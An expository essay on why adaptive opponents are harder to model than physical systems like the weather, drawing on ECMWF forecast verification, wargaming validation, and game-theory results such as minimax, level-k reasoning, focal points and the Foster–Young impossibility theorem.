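# Why simulating adaptive opponents is harder than simulating physical systems

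## What changes when the thing simulated is an opponent

A simulation is a simplified model that people run forward to see what might happen. Engineers simulate bridges under load, meteorologists simulate the atmosphere, and military staffs simulate wars, often in wargames, where human players make the decisions for each side. A simulated war, unlike a simulated bridge, has to represent an adaptive opponent, which is a party with its own aims that changes its actions in response to what the planner does or what it expects the planner to do. Commercial rivals, smugglers and chess players are also adaptive opponents. In all these fields, the usefulness of testing a plan on a model depends on how closely the model behaves like the real thing.

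Validation is the work of checking this. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, borrows a definition from computer simulation that a valid model has "a satisfactory range of accuracy" for its intended use. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, stresses the word "satisfactory". A model that matched reality in every detail would be as useless as the map in Jorge Luis Borges's story, which was the same size as the empire it showed. Oreskes (1994), in *Verification Validation and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argues on logical grounds that a model can be proven true only if the system it describes is closed, and few systems outside mathematics are. A validated model is therefore one with a good record in a stated range of uses. According to RAND's *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, building that record is fairly straightforward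 where a model rests on settled theories and reliable data. Weather forecasting comes close to meeting those conditions.

### How weather forecasts earned trust

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) collects 800 million observations a day, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and feeds about 60 million of them into its physics-based model. The model starts from an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere, uses the laws of motion and heat to compute the state a little later, and repeats this step to forecast up to two weeks ahead. ECMWF then scores the forecast against the actual weather. Because the same laws hold the next day, the forecasters can correct the model and test it again. The forecast also has no effect on the weather, so a cyclone warning may lead people to leave the coast but will not change the cyclone's track.

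Decades of this routine have steadily improved forecasts. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that the error in five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 kilometres up has fallen by 40 per cent since 1985. Near the ground, where hills, snow and still winter air make temperature harder to forecast, the error has fallen by 25 per cent over thirty years. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of near-ground temperature forecasts with large errors, above 5 degrees on ECMWF's error score, fell from about 7 per cent to 3 per cent in twenty years. It also reports that the average error in a tropical cyclone's position, three days ahead, is just under 150 kilometres, the lowest so far.

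The cyclone record is partly due to an easier season. Forecasters can tell because they score each new version of the model alongside forecasts from ERA5, a system that ECMWF has kept fixed. If both improve together, the weather has probably become more predictable, whereas a gain relative to ERA5 reflects the forecasters' own improvements. Relative to ERA5, cyclone errors have been roughly level for several years.

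Since February 2025 ECMWF has also issued forecasts from an AI model, AIFS, which learns from an archive of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that its errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent below those of the physics-based model in the medium range, which runs to about fifteen days. For rain, the improvement amounts to between half a day and a full day of extra warning. AIFS still tends to underestimate how strong cyclones will become. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* gives its grid spacing as 31 kilometres, against 9 for the physics-based model. The archive goes back to 1979, and weather that old still helps to forecast new weather, which is good evidence that the rules governing the atmosphere have not changed. An opponent can change how he behaves, so his conduct in 1979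 would be a much weaker guide to his conduct now.

ECMWF can also measure its own uncertainty. It runs about fifty forecasts from slightly different starting points. If it has estimated its uncertainty correctly, the spread among the forecasts should on average equal the error of their mean. Haiden and colleagues found that the two matched very well for large-scale pressure patterns in the winter of 2024–25. For temperature, the spread was too small, which forecasters can detect and work to correct.

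All this success has come in forecasting a chaotic system, in which small errors in the starting conditions grow until they swamp the forecast. If an error doubles every T days, a starting error e becomes e × 2^(t/T) after t days, so the forecast stays within a tolerable error L for T × log₂(L/e) days. Halving the starting error always adds just T days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, whose model gave a doubling time of five days. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in starting data would add more than sixteen days. WeatherNation's *Predictability Limit* reports much lower estimates from the Penn State meteorologist Fuqing Zhang, who found that reliable forecasts reach nine or ten days and that better technology might add four or five. One reason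 for the difference is that the smallest errors, at the scale of single storms, grow fastest and then spread into larger weather systems, so each further refinement of the data adds less time to the forecast.

The exact limit is now in some doubt. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to work backwards from the weather that followed to the starting conditions that would have predicted it best. These conditions cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond thirty days. But finding them required knowing the outcome, and whether anyone can find such conditions in real time remains open. The same conditions helped a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less, cutting its error by at most 21 per cent, on day four. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather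 Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts, and the gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. Some of the original improvement had evidently come from compensating for GraphCast's faults.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) find, in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, that accurate AI weather models lack the "butterfly effect", the explosive growth of the smallest errors, because the training data leave out fast, small-scale weather. Versions of Pangu-Weather that advance a day at a time stay skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that advances an hour at a time, and so takes in more of the fast detail, stays skilful for only 2.0 days. The coarser models seem to learn the average influence of small-scale weather without its rapid errors. The two-week limit on forecasts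 may therefore not be a law of nature. More experiments can settle the dispute, because 2020's weather is on record and anyone can forecast it again.

### Five kinds of indeterminacy

Chaotic systems can be hard to predict without being opponents, so "hard to predict" is too broad a description. According to Rubel, the wargaming theorist John Hanley proposed a more precise one, which sorts problems by their indeterminacy, meaning what the planner does not know about the starting conditions or about the effects of acting on them. The examples below come mostly from Rubel's article.

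| Kind | What the planner does not know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that matters | The load a bridge will bear, given accepted formulae, accurate measurements and sound materials |
| Statistical | The starting state, beyond its probabilities | Which stretch of ocean a submarine is in |
| Stochastic | How a process will turn out this time | Whether a missile with an 80 per cent hit rate strikes its target |
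| Strategic | What the other side will choose | A game of chess, in which both players see the whole board |
| Structural | Which elements matter, or how they work | How an offensive will affect an enemy leadership's willingness to negotiate |

Measurement and computing work well against statistical and stochastic indeterminacy. More sensors narrow down where a submarine is, and repeated rolls show a die's odds even though no sensor can reveal how the next roll will land. Rubel describes a board game at the Naval War College in which a small fleet belonging to Red, the opponent, destroyed a larger fleet belonging to Blue, the planner's own side. Red needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die and got one or the other five times in a row. The chance of that is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about three in ten thousand. People who play the game once may draw a lesson about fleets from this result,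 but running the game ten thousand times on a computer shows how rare it is.

Chess has no hidden state to measure and no chance events to average over, yet each player remains uncertain of the other's next move. Computing power helps a lot, since a program can look further ahead and find strong replies to whatever the opponent may do, but finding strong replies is different from predicting what this opponent will do. Rubel similarly cautions that the answers from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, depend on how much freedom the opponent has.

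The submarine example shows how a problem can change from one kind to another. While the captain keeps to his patrol, the searchers have a statistical problem, and every extra sensor helps. Once he hears them and heads for water they aren't searching, the probabilities of where he is depend on the search plan, so the searchers can no longer calculate them before planning.

Structural indeterminacy is a different obstacle, because more data help only if somebody knows which data to collect. A military staff may count every enemy aircraft but leave out of its model the quarrel among ministers that will decide whether the war continues. Research can sometimes find the missing element and make the problem more tractable, but a faster computer running the same incomplete model will not.

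Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general, had drawn much the same line in *On War*. Strategy, in the words that Murphy quotes, is not "the action of a living force upon a lifeless mass" but "the collision of two living forces". Elsewhere in the book Clausewitz separates war from the mechanical arts on the ground that in war the will is directed at an object that reacts. For anyone who builds a model of that object, the trouble takes four forms:

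- Opponents react: they change what they are doing once the plan begins to affect them.
- Opponents learn: a method that beats them today shows them what to guard against tomorrow.
- Opponents deceive: they can plant the evidence from which the planner builds the model.
- Opponents anticipate: they can guess what the model predicts and do something else.

Each of these weakens the routine that made weather forecasts trustworthy. Wars are few, and no two have the same participants. Even a game, which is easy to repeat, can't be run again with only the random numbers changed, as Perla (2007) points out in *Wargaming and analysis*, because the players have learned from the first round. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, judged the central models of combat analysis to be almost entirely unvalidated and expected that most could never be adequately validated, though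 he still thought them useful. Computers have improved enormously since 1991, but they have not supplied the repeated wars against unchanging enemies needed to build a record like that of weather forecasts.

### Regular crowds and unruly weather

The contrast between nature and people is not absolute. Some physical systems are barely predictable. In an assessment printed by Haiden and Chevallier, ECMWF's technical advisers saw no statistically robust gain in skill at predicting warm summer and cold winter spells three and four weeks ahead. The seasonal forecast for the winter of 2024–25 also missed the cold in North America. People in large numbers, on the other hand, can be very regular. Rush hour comes at much the same time every weekday, and insurers' business depends on predicting how many of their customers will crash.

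An insurer can forecast its total claims without knowing which drivers will crash. Suppose that 100,000 drivers each have a 5 per cent chance of making a claim in a year, independently of one another. The insurer should expect 5,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 69, so the total will usually fall within 3 per cent of the forecast. Unexpected individual outcomes cancel out because the drivers act for their own reasons, and hardly any of them are trying to upset the insurer's forecast.

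Without those conditions, the regularity disappears. If a ring of fraudsters discovers which claims the insurer pays without inspection, those claims will multiply, and last year's rate will be a poor guide until the insurer catches up. Traffic can shift in a similar way without any hostility, when drivers hear a forecast of congestion and take another road. Averaging also helps little with a hostile government or a rival firm, where a handful of people make the important decisions together.

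War contains both sorts of problem. Rubel considers the physical effects of battle, and even some of the human ones, reasonably easy to predict. Outflanked units tend to lose cohesion, and generals about to lose their supply routes usually withdraw. He finds the effects on populations and national leaders far harder to assess. The useful distinction is therefore between things whose behavior doesn't depend on the planner's intentions and things that adjust to the planner, and people can fall into either group. Seasonal weather forecasts may be nearly worthless, but scoring thirty years of them shows how little to rely on the next one. A record of an opponent's past conduct offers weaker assurance, since the opponent may also know the record and depart from it when that is advantageous.

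## Opponents who react

A planner who expects an opponent to depart from his record can prepare for that, but the opponent can foresee this too. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this regress in a 1928 book on economic forecasting with a Sherlock Holmes story, which Carter (1988) retells in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. As it leaves, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform and assumes that Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. The train stops only at Canterbury on the way. Each man must choose a station without knowing the other's choice, and if they choose the same one, Moriarty will kill Holmes. If Moriarty is heading for Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on the train.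 Moriarty can anticipate that too, and the reasoning has no end.

### Solving the chase

Sixteen years later, Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann gave an answer in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). To reach it, they assigned every outcome a payoff, a number for how much Moriarty would like it. Holmes wants this number to be as low as possible. Game theorists call such a contest zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

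| Payoff to Moriarty | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes on to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gains 100 if he kills Holmes at either station. He gains nothing if Holmes escapes at Canterbury but is still in England, and he loses 50 if Holmes reaches the Continent.

A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the other side. Moriarty's best response is to go where Holmes goes, and Holmes's is to go where Moriarty does not. Whichever stations they pick, one of them would have done better to switch. The solution is for each to use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities.

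Let m be the probability that Moriarty goes on to Dover. If Holmes goes there too, Moriarty's average payoff is 100m − 50(1 − m), or 150m − 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, it is 0 × m + 100(1 − m), or 100 − 100m. Raising m increases the first figure and lowers the second. Moriarty has to assume that Holmes will choose whichever station gives him less, so he does best to make the two equal:

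150m − 50 = 100 − 100m, so 250m = 150 and m = 3/5.

Holmes can reason in the same way. If he goes to Dover with probability h, Moriarty averages 100h by going to Dover and −50h + 100(1 − h), or 100 − 150h, by stopping at Canterbury. These are equal when 250h = 100, so h = 2/5.

With these mixtures, Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40 and Holmes can prevent him from averaging more, so 40 is the value of the game. They meet if both go to Dover or both stop at Canterbury, which has a probability of (3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 12/25, or 48 per cent. Holmes has a 16 per cent chance of reaching the Continent and a 36 per cent chance of escaping at Canterbury.

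The two mixtures form an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Each man could announce his probabilities without helping the other, as long as he kept secret the station he had drawn. Von Neumann had shown in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a solution of this kind. His minimax theorem holds that the most one player can guarantee himself equals the least the other can hold him to. The French mathematician Émile Borel had studied such games earlier but had not proved the theorem, as von Neumann pointed out in a later dispute over priority.

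Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* compares this solution with tossing a fair coin. If both men toss one, they meet half the time, but Moriarty's average payoff is only 37.5 because Holmes reaches the Continent more often. That average looks slightly better for Holmes, but if Moriarty found out that Holmes was tossing a coin, he could go to Dover every time and average 50. Against the 2/5 mixture, he cannot average more than 40, even if he knows the probabilities.

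In Arthur Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought this ending somewhat misleading, since Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when he left London. Carter objects that nobody can be 48 per cent dead. The figure is Holmes's chance of dying, calculated before the journey, and Doyle's ending is the most likely of the four combinations of stations that the solution allows. A single journey could hardly confirm or refute the recommended probabilities.

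### The bad road

Commanders have the same problem when an enemy must guess where they will attack. Luttwak (2002), in *Strategy*, argues that war follows a "paradoxical" logic because it is waged against "live, reacting people". Steven Postrel describes Luttwak's best-known illustration in Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*. A general can advance along a wide, paved road or a narrow, rocky one. The rocky road will disable vehicles, tire the troops and slow them down, but the defender can see this too and will block the paved road. The rocky road may then be the better choice because it is harder to travel.

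The general accepts broken vehicles in order to surprise the enemy. Luttwak rates surprise very highly because a surprised enemy briefly does not react at all, which leaves the attacker with something closer to an engineering problem.

However, "take the bad road" would fail as a rule once the defender learned it. Postrel, writing in Reason, explains the paradox by an equilibrium in which the attacker chooses each road with a certain probability. Suppose that the defender can block only one road, that an unopposed attack is worth 100 to the attacker by the paved road and 60 by the rocky one, and that a blocked attack is worth nothing. The steps used for Holmes and Moriarty give the rocky road a probability of 5/8, so the attacker should take it more often than the paved one. If the rocky road deteriorates until an unopposed attack along it is worth only 30, he should take it even more often,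 about 77 per cent of the time, because the defender has less to fear from that road and leaves it open more often. The attacker's average result still falls from 37.5 to about 23.

### What a prediction is worth

Neither side in these solutions tries to predict the other. A simpler game, matching pennies, shows how much prediction would add. Two players each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium both show heads half the time, and the value of the game is 0. A matcher who predicts the other coin correctly with probability q earns an average of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, a round. With 70 per cent accuracy, he earns 0.40. If the other player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability, q is one half and the matcher earns nothing on average, whatever method he uses to predict.

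The opponent's habits therefore limit how much the matcher can win by predicting him. If he shows heads 60 per cent of the time, with no other pattern, the best forecast is "heads" every time, which wins the matcher 0.20 a round on average. This is called exploitation, in which a player departs from equilibrium to profit from a pattern in the opponent's play. But always showing heads is also a pattern. An opponent who notices it can switch to tails and win 1 a round, and a single such round wipes out the average gains from five. People are poor at choosing randomly, so there is often something to exploit, but the exploiter has to judge how soon the opponent will notice.

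In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling describes random choice as protection against an opponent's reasoning and one's own unnoticed habits. The protection works only if the opponent can't observe the draw or the preparations that follow it. A commander who draws lots for a landing place must still write orders and load ships, and a spy who reads the orders can learn the place without having to predict it.

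### How far ahead to think

If an opponent is not choosing at random, the best reply depends on how far he reasons. Level-k reasoning counts the steps of "he thinks that I think" that a player takes. A level-0 player follows a habit or picks arbitrarily, a level-1 player responds best to level 0, a level-2 player responds best to level 1, and so on. In the train story, suppose that a level-0 Holmes stays on to Dover. A level-1 Moriarty follows him there, so a level-2 Holmes gets off at Canterbury. A level-3 Moriarty stops at Canterbury to catch him, so a level-4 Holmes stays on to Dover. The best reply is to reason one step further than the opponent, and going beyond that can lead to the wrong choice. If Moriarty has taken only one step, the level-2 Holmes survives, but the level-4 Holmes meets him at Dover.

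In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom to each choose a number from 0 to 100, to find out how many steps of reasoning people take. The person closest to a set fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13. If the fraction is two-thirds, nobody has reason to choose a number above 67, because the average can't exceed 100. If everybody sees this, nobody has reason to go above 44, and repeating the argument eventually leads to 0, the only equilibrium.

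None of the 67 people who played this version chose 0 in the first round. Their average was 36.73, so the target was about 24.5. A level-k player who starts from 50, the middle of the range, and multiplies by two-thirds at each step would have done as follows.

| Steps of reasoning | Number chosen | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
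| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Unlimited (the equilibrium) | 0 | 24.5 |

Reasoning three steps ahead worked less well than reasoning two, and a perfectly logical player who assumed everyone else was too would have done barely better than someone who picked 50 without thinking. In another version, with a fraction of one half, the average was 27.05 and the target about 13.5, again close to the second-step choice of 12.5. In both versions, almost half of the choices were near the first or second step, and only 6 to 10 per cent were at the third step or beyond.

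Each group played four rounds and saw the results after every one. In the two-thirds version, the four groups' median choices fell from 28–35 in the first round to 3–10 in the last. Nagel found little sign that the players were learning to think further ahead. Counting from the previous round's average, two steps of reasoning remained the most common depth in most groups. The players were reasoning about as far as before from a lower starting point, and 0 became a better answer only because the others' choices had fallen towards it. Nobody could have worked out from the rules alone how fast those choices would fall. Classroom guesses for a small prize also don't show how many steps a general or a rival firm will take, so a planner would need evidence about that particular opponent.

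### Can a planner do without an opponent model?

An opponent model is the planner's representation of how the opponent will choose, whether held in a person's head or computed by a program. Holmes can solve the train chase without one. He needs the payoff table and a way to draw lots, but he can ignore Moriarty's character and depth of reasoning. If this held generally, planners could avoid much of the difficulty of simulating opponents by computing an equilibrium and playing their part in it. Schelling accepts that it holds for zero-sum games, in which minimax play turns the contest into "two essentially unilateral decisions".

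Even in those games, a player who uses the safe equilibrium strategy can miss out on larger gains. Moriarty's equilibrium mixture earns him 40 on average whatever Holmes does, even if Holmes goes to Dover every time, when an accurate prediction would earn Moriarty 100. In poker and some other games, though, many mistakes do cost a player money against equilibrium play, which helps to explain why programs that play near equilibrium have beaten strong players.

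The planner must also know the payoffs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern invented theirs. If Moriarty minded an escape to the Continent twice as much, at −100, he should go to Dover two-thirds of the time and Holmes one-third, and the chance of a meeting would drop from 48 to 44 per cent. The change is small, but a planner has to estimate what a real enemy wants, and that is already a step in modelling him. Players who meet many times may be able to learn from results without knowing the payoffs, but Holmes makes this choice only once.

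With three or more parties, the minimax guarantee no longer applies, because the others may combine. Suppose three states are dividing 90 billion dollars and any two can overrule the third. If two agree to take 45 billion each, the third can offer one of them 50 billion and keep 40. The state now left out can then make a better offer, and any division can be upset in this way. Each state's share depends on whom the others will trust. Luttwak sees a similar process in the history of conquest. Victories alarm neutral states, which join the losing side, and a conqueror who keeps doing what has worked passes a "culminating point" and collapses, as Napoleon and Hitler did. Luttwak overstates this when he says it happens unfailingly, since some empires have lasted for centuries. Still, a two-sided model of a war would leave out the neutral states.

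Shared interests cause a different problem, because they can give a game several equilibria. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) gives an example in which two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly they get 5 each, and if both are aggressive they get 2 each. If only one is friendly, he gets 0 and the aggressor gets 4. It is an equilibrium for both to be friendly, and also for both to be aggressive. A player who expects friendliness with probability x averages 5x by being friendly and 4x + 2(1 − x) by being aggressive, so he should be friendly only if x is above two-thirds, which he can't work out from the payoffs. Being aggressive guarantees him at least 2 but gives up any chance of 5.

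In another of Myerson's examples, two people want the same property. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, each loses 1. There are two equilibria in which one person claims and the other defers. If each person plays his part in the equilibrium that favours him, both claim and both lose. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where each side gets the same payoff whichever equilibrium strategies the two choose. The property game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each person claims nine times in ten, but the losses when both claim cancel out the gains, so each averages zero. People can do better by following customs about who owns what.

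Schelling called whatever draws people to the same equilibrium a focal point. He asked an informal sample of people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner they could not consult, and 36 chose heads while 6 chose tails. When he asked where they would meet a stranger in New York with no place arranged, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. His respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, and he suspected that this explained the choice of station. People from elsewhere might well choose another place, and we could not predict which from the rules of the game alone.

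Focal points can also settle conflicts, sometimes to one side's disadvantage. Schelling asked people to imagine two parachutists who must meet but dislike walking. One knows where the other has landed, and the other knows only that his partner knows this. Nearly everyone who took the better-informed role accepted that he would have to do all the walking. Schelling observes that in such games "neither rival can gain by outsmarting the other", since each loses unless he does what the other expects.

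Schelling reverses the train story by supposing that Holmes and Moriarty want to get off at the same station. Their success might then depend on something they saw on the platform, an announcement over a loudspeaker or a shared memory. An analyst working from the payoff table would have discarded all of this as irrelevant. Schelling concludes that no one can work out by pure deduction what two minds will recognise in common, any more than one can prove that a joke is funny. Testing it takes at least two people. The same difficulty arises in limited wars. An advancing army may stop at a river because both sides see it as the natural place to stop, and whether they see it that way depends on the two sides.

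*Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) examines how von Neumann applied equilibrium reasoning to the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. He saw the standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war. The only equilibrium when purely self-interested sides play this game once is for both to attack, so von Neumann urged an immediate American attack. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered preventive war but decided against it.

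Field takes the forty years of nuclear peace that followed as evidence against the assumption that people are rational and purely self-interested. Another possible explanation keeps that assumption but changes the game. Myerson shows that players who face a Prisoner's Dilemma and then the friendly-or-aggressive game may cooperate in both. With his payoffs, a player who attacks in the first game gains 2, but loses 3 in the second if the other player then stops being friendly. Each superpower likewise had reason to fear later retaliation if it attacked. One peaceful outcome can't settle which explanation is right. Either way, von Neumann correctly solved the game he wrote down but misjudged what the two governments wanted or how far ahead they were looking.

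## Opponents who learn and opponents who deceive

A planner who misjudges what an opponent wants may be able to correct the mistake by watching him. Meteorologists improved their models this way, but the atmosphere did not adapt to what they learned. When two players study each other, each changes his moves as he learns, and the other sees those moves and adjusts. As Young (2007) writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". Young, an economist, had earlier proved with the statistician Dean Foster that in some games this feedback never settles down.

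### A game with private prizes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, begin with a game of matching pennies played for treats instead of money. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they don't. The loser buys the winner a treat, which depends on which sides the coins show.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
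| A shows heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A shows tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

A and B play once a day. Their tastes never change, and each knows only their own. If the prize were a dollar, both would know the fifty-fifty solution, and each could predict that the other would follow it. When the prizes are coke and chips, the right probability for A depends on how much B likes each, which A doesn't know.

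Suppose for now that both care only about today's prize. Over ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. A therefore expects tails and shows tails. But if B is also a good forecaster, she expects A to show tails, so she shows heads and A's forecast fails. The same problem arises whenever a forecast leads either player to pick a definite side. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them is choosing at random and the other estimates the probabilities about correctly.

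A rational player, however, chooses at random only if both sides of the coin look equally good. In Foster and Young's example, B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127. Writing u for the value she puts on an outcome, she is indifferent only if

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake).

Suppose she values getting chips at 3, getting coke at 5, buying a cone at −2 and buying a shake at −3. Showing heads is then worth about 2.4 to her and showing tails about −2.0, so she is certain to show heads. She would be indifferent only if she believed A would show heads with probability exactly 6/13.

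B bases her forecast on her initial beliefs and the record of play. Ten days of play can produce only about a million different records, so she has a finite list of possible forecasts. If her tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that a given forecast balances the equation is zero, and because the list is finite, the probability that any of them does is also zero. The same reasoning applies to A and to every later day. Neither player ever randomises, so every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

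### What the theorem states

Players who care about the future have more options, such as sacrificing a prize today to find out how the other responds. Foster and Young's theorem covers them too. It needs a precise meaning for "learning to predict". Let p_t be the probabilities that a player assigns to the opponent's moves on day t, and q_t the probabilities with which the opponent actually chooses. The player learns to predict if the average squared error,

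(1/T) × Σ |p_t − q_t|², summed over days 1 to T,

goes to zero as T grows. Occasional mistakes do no harm. A player who blundered only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have made just 100 mistakes in 10,000 days. But someone who forecasts even chances every day, against an opponent who always picks a definite side, has an average squared error of 0.5 for ever, even if half the coins come up heads.

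The theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each available move some probability. Each payoff then receives a small random adjustment, drawn once before play begins and known only to the player concerned. Both players are perfectly rational, may discount the future differently, and may use any learning rule that relies only on observed moves. If the adjustments are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other's moves, and play never settles close to equilibrium. A better algorithm or a longer record would not help, because the result holds for every such rule and an endless record.

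The proof for patient players works by contradiction. Suppose both players forecast well over a long stretch. Either could get about zero on average by tossing a fair coin every day, and because one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, neither can expect much more than zero. If A were almost certain to show heads tomorrow, B would foresee it, show tails, and toss a fair coin from then on. That would earn her clearly more than zero, which is impossible. So both must randomise every day for an arbitrarily long stretch. They will do so only if they are indifferent between heads and tails throughout, which again has probability zero.

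The short-sighted players failed every day, but failure can be less frequent. Foster and Young's published abstract describes forecasts that are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". In a corollary, they extend the result to any finite game whose payoffs are adjusted by normally distributed amounts, but they prove only that failure there has some positive probability, which could be small.

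### A grain of truth

Eight years earlier, Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, had proved a result that sounds like the opposite. Their players begin with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using and update them by Bayes's rule, which shifts weight towards the strategies that best predicted the observed moves. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that the player assigns positive probability to the others' actual strategies, all the players eventually predict the course of play accurately.

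A player can learn an opponent's strategy even if he initially gives it only a small probability. Suppose he is 99 per cent sure that she is tossing a fair coin and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that she alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails. A fair coin would produce ten results in that exact order only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so after seeing them he should be about 91 per cent sure that she alternates. If he had given that possibility zero probability, no amount of alternation would have changed his mind.

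The economist John Nachbar objected that the condition is hard to meet. Foster and Young illustrate his point with two short-sighted players who each believe that the other is tossing a biased coin, and who consider every possible bias. But each player's best response to such a belief is almost always to choose one particular side, based on past results. Neither is tossing a coin of any kind, so neither has considered what the other is really doing.

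Nachbar (1997) shows in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that the problem is general. Suppose each player is ready to learn any strategy that a reasonably short computer program could carry out. For any such program that A uses in matching pennies, B can write one that beats it every time by running A's program and showing the other side of the coin. B's program is only a few lines longer, so A should be ready to learn it too. But if A were ready to learn it, his own program could not be his best choice. The best response to such open-minded beliefs therefore lies outside the set of programs that the players can learn to predict, and each player chooses a strategy that the other had ruled out.

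Nachbar claims only that players may fail to predict each other, not that they must or even probably will. Foster and Young prove that players must fail in the games their theorem covers. Kalai and Lehrer's result still holds, but it applies to players whose expectations already fit each other's behaviour to some degree before the first move. That may be true of two firms that have competed for decades, but it probably isn't true of an army facing an unfamiliar enemy.

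### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Learning can make behaviour hard to predict even when nobody is trying to outguess anybody. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two players of rock-paper-scissors who simply repeat what works. If x is the frequency with which a player uses a move, it changes at the rate

x × (average payoff of that move − average payoff of all the player's moves).

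A winner scores 1 and a loser loses 1. In a tie, one player gains a set amount and the other loses it. When that amount is zero, the frequencies of the players' moves circle regularly around the equilibrium of one-third each. The researchers list how fast small differences grow from five starting points. Three of the five led to chaos when the amount was 0.25, and four did when it was 0.5. In the fastest case, a tiny difference in the starting frequencies doubled about every 11 units of the model's time, much as small errors grow in a weather forecast. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary one will be.

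When an opponent's learning follows a regular pattern, a player who can extrapolate even crudely can improve his score. When the learning is chaotic, most of that advantage disappears. Sato and his colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either in equilibrium or in chaos, because any other pattern would be worth exploiting. The players in their model are very simple, though, and chaos under one learning rule is only weak evidence about people. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied randomly generated games with many possible moves and found that the range of conditions in which learning settles to a fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

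### What a planner can still learn

Averages may stay regular even when individual moves do not. Suppose two people play matching pennies using a learning rule known as fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the other will go on showing heads as often as before and responds accordingly. The long-run share of heads converges to the equilibrium share, although each day's move is a definite heads or tails and the players keep misjudging it. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* likens calling this convergence to saying that the moon converges to the earth because the earth lies at the centre of its path. An outside observer could forecast the share quite well, but the forecast would be of limited use to a commander who has to meet the next attack and so needs to predict individual moves.

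A player can also do reasonably well without predicting the opponent. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what he would have earned by playing the single best move in every round, given what the opponent actually did. No-regret learning rules make the average regret per round shrink towards zero against any opponent. One such rule, multiplicative weights, chooses moves at random, favouring those that would have done well so far. With N moves and payoffs between −1 and 1, its expected total regret over T rounds is at most √(2T ln N) if the player tunes it for that length. For 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, this is about 118, or 0.012 a round. If the opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the matcher could win an average of 0.20 a round by always showing heads, and the rule earns him at least 0.188 on average.

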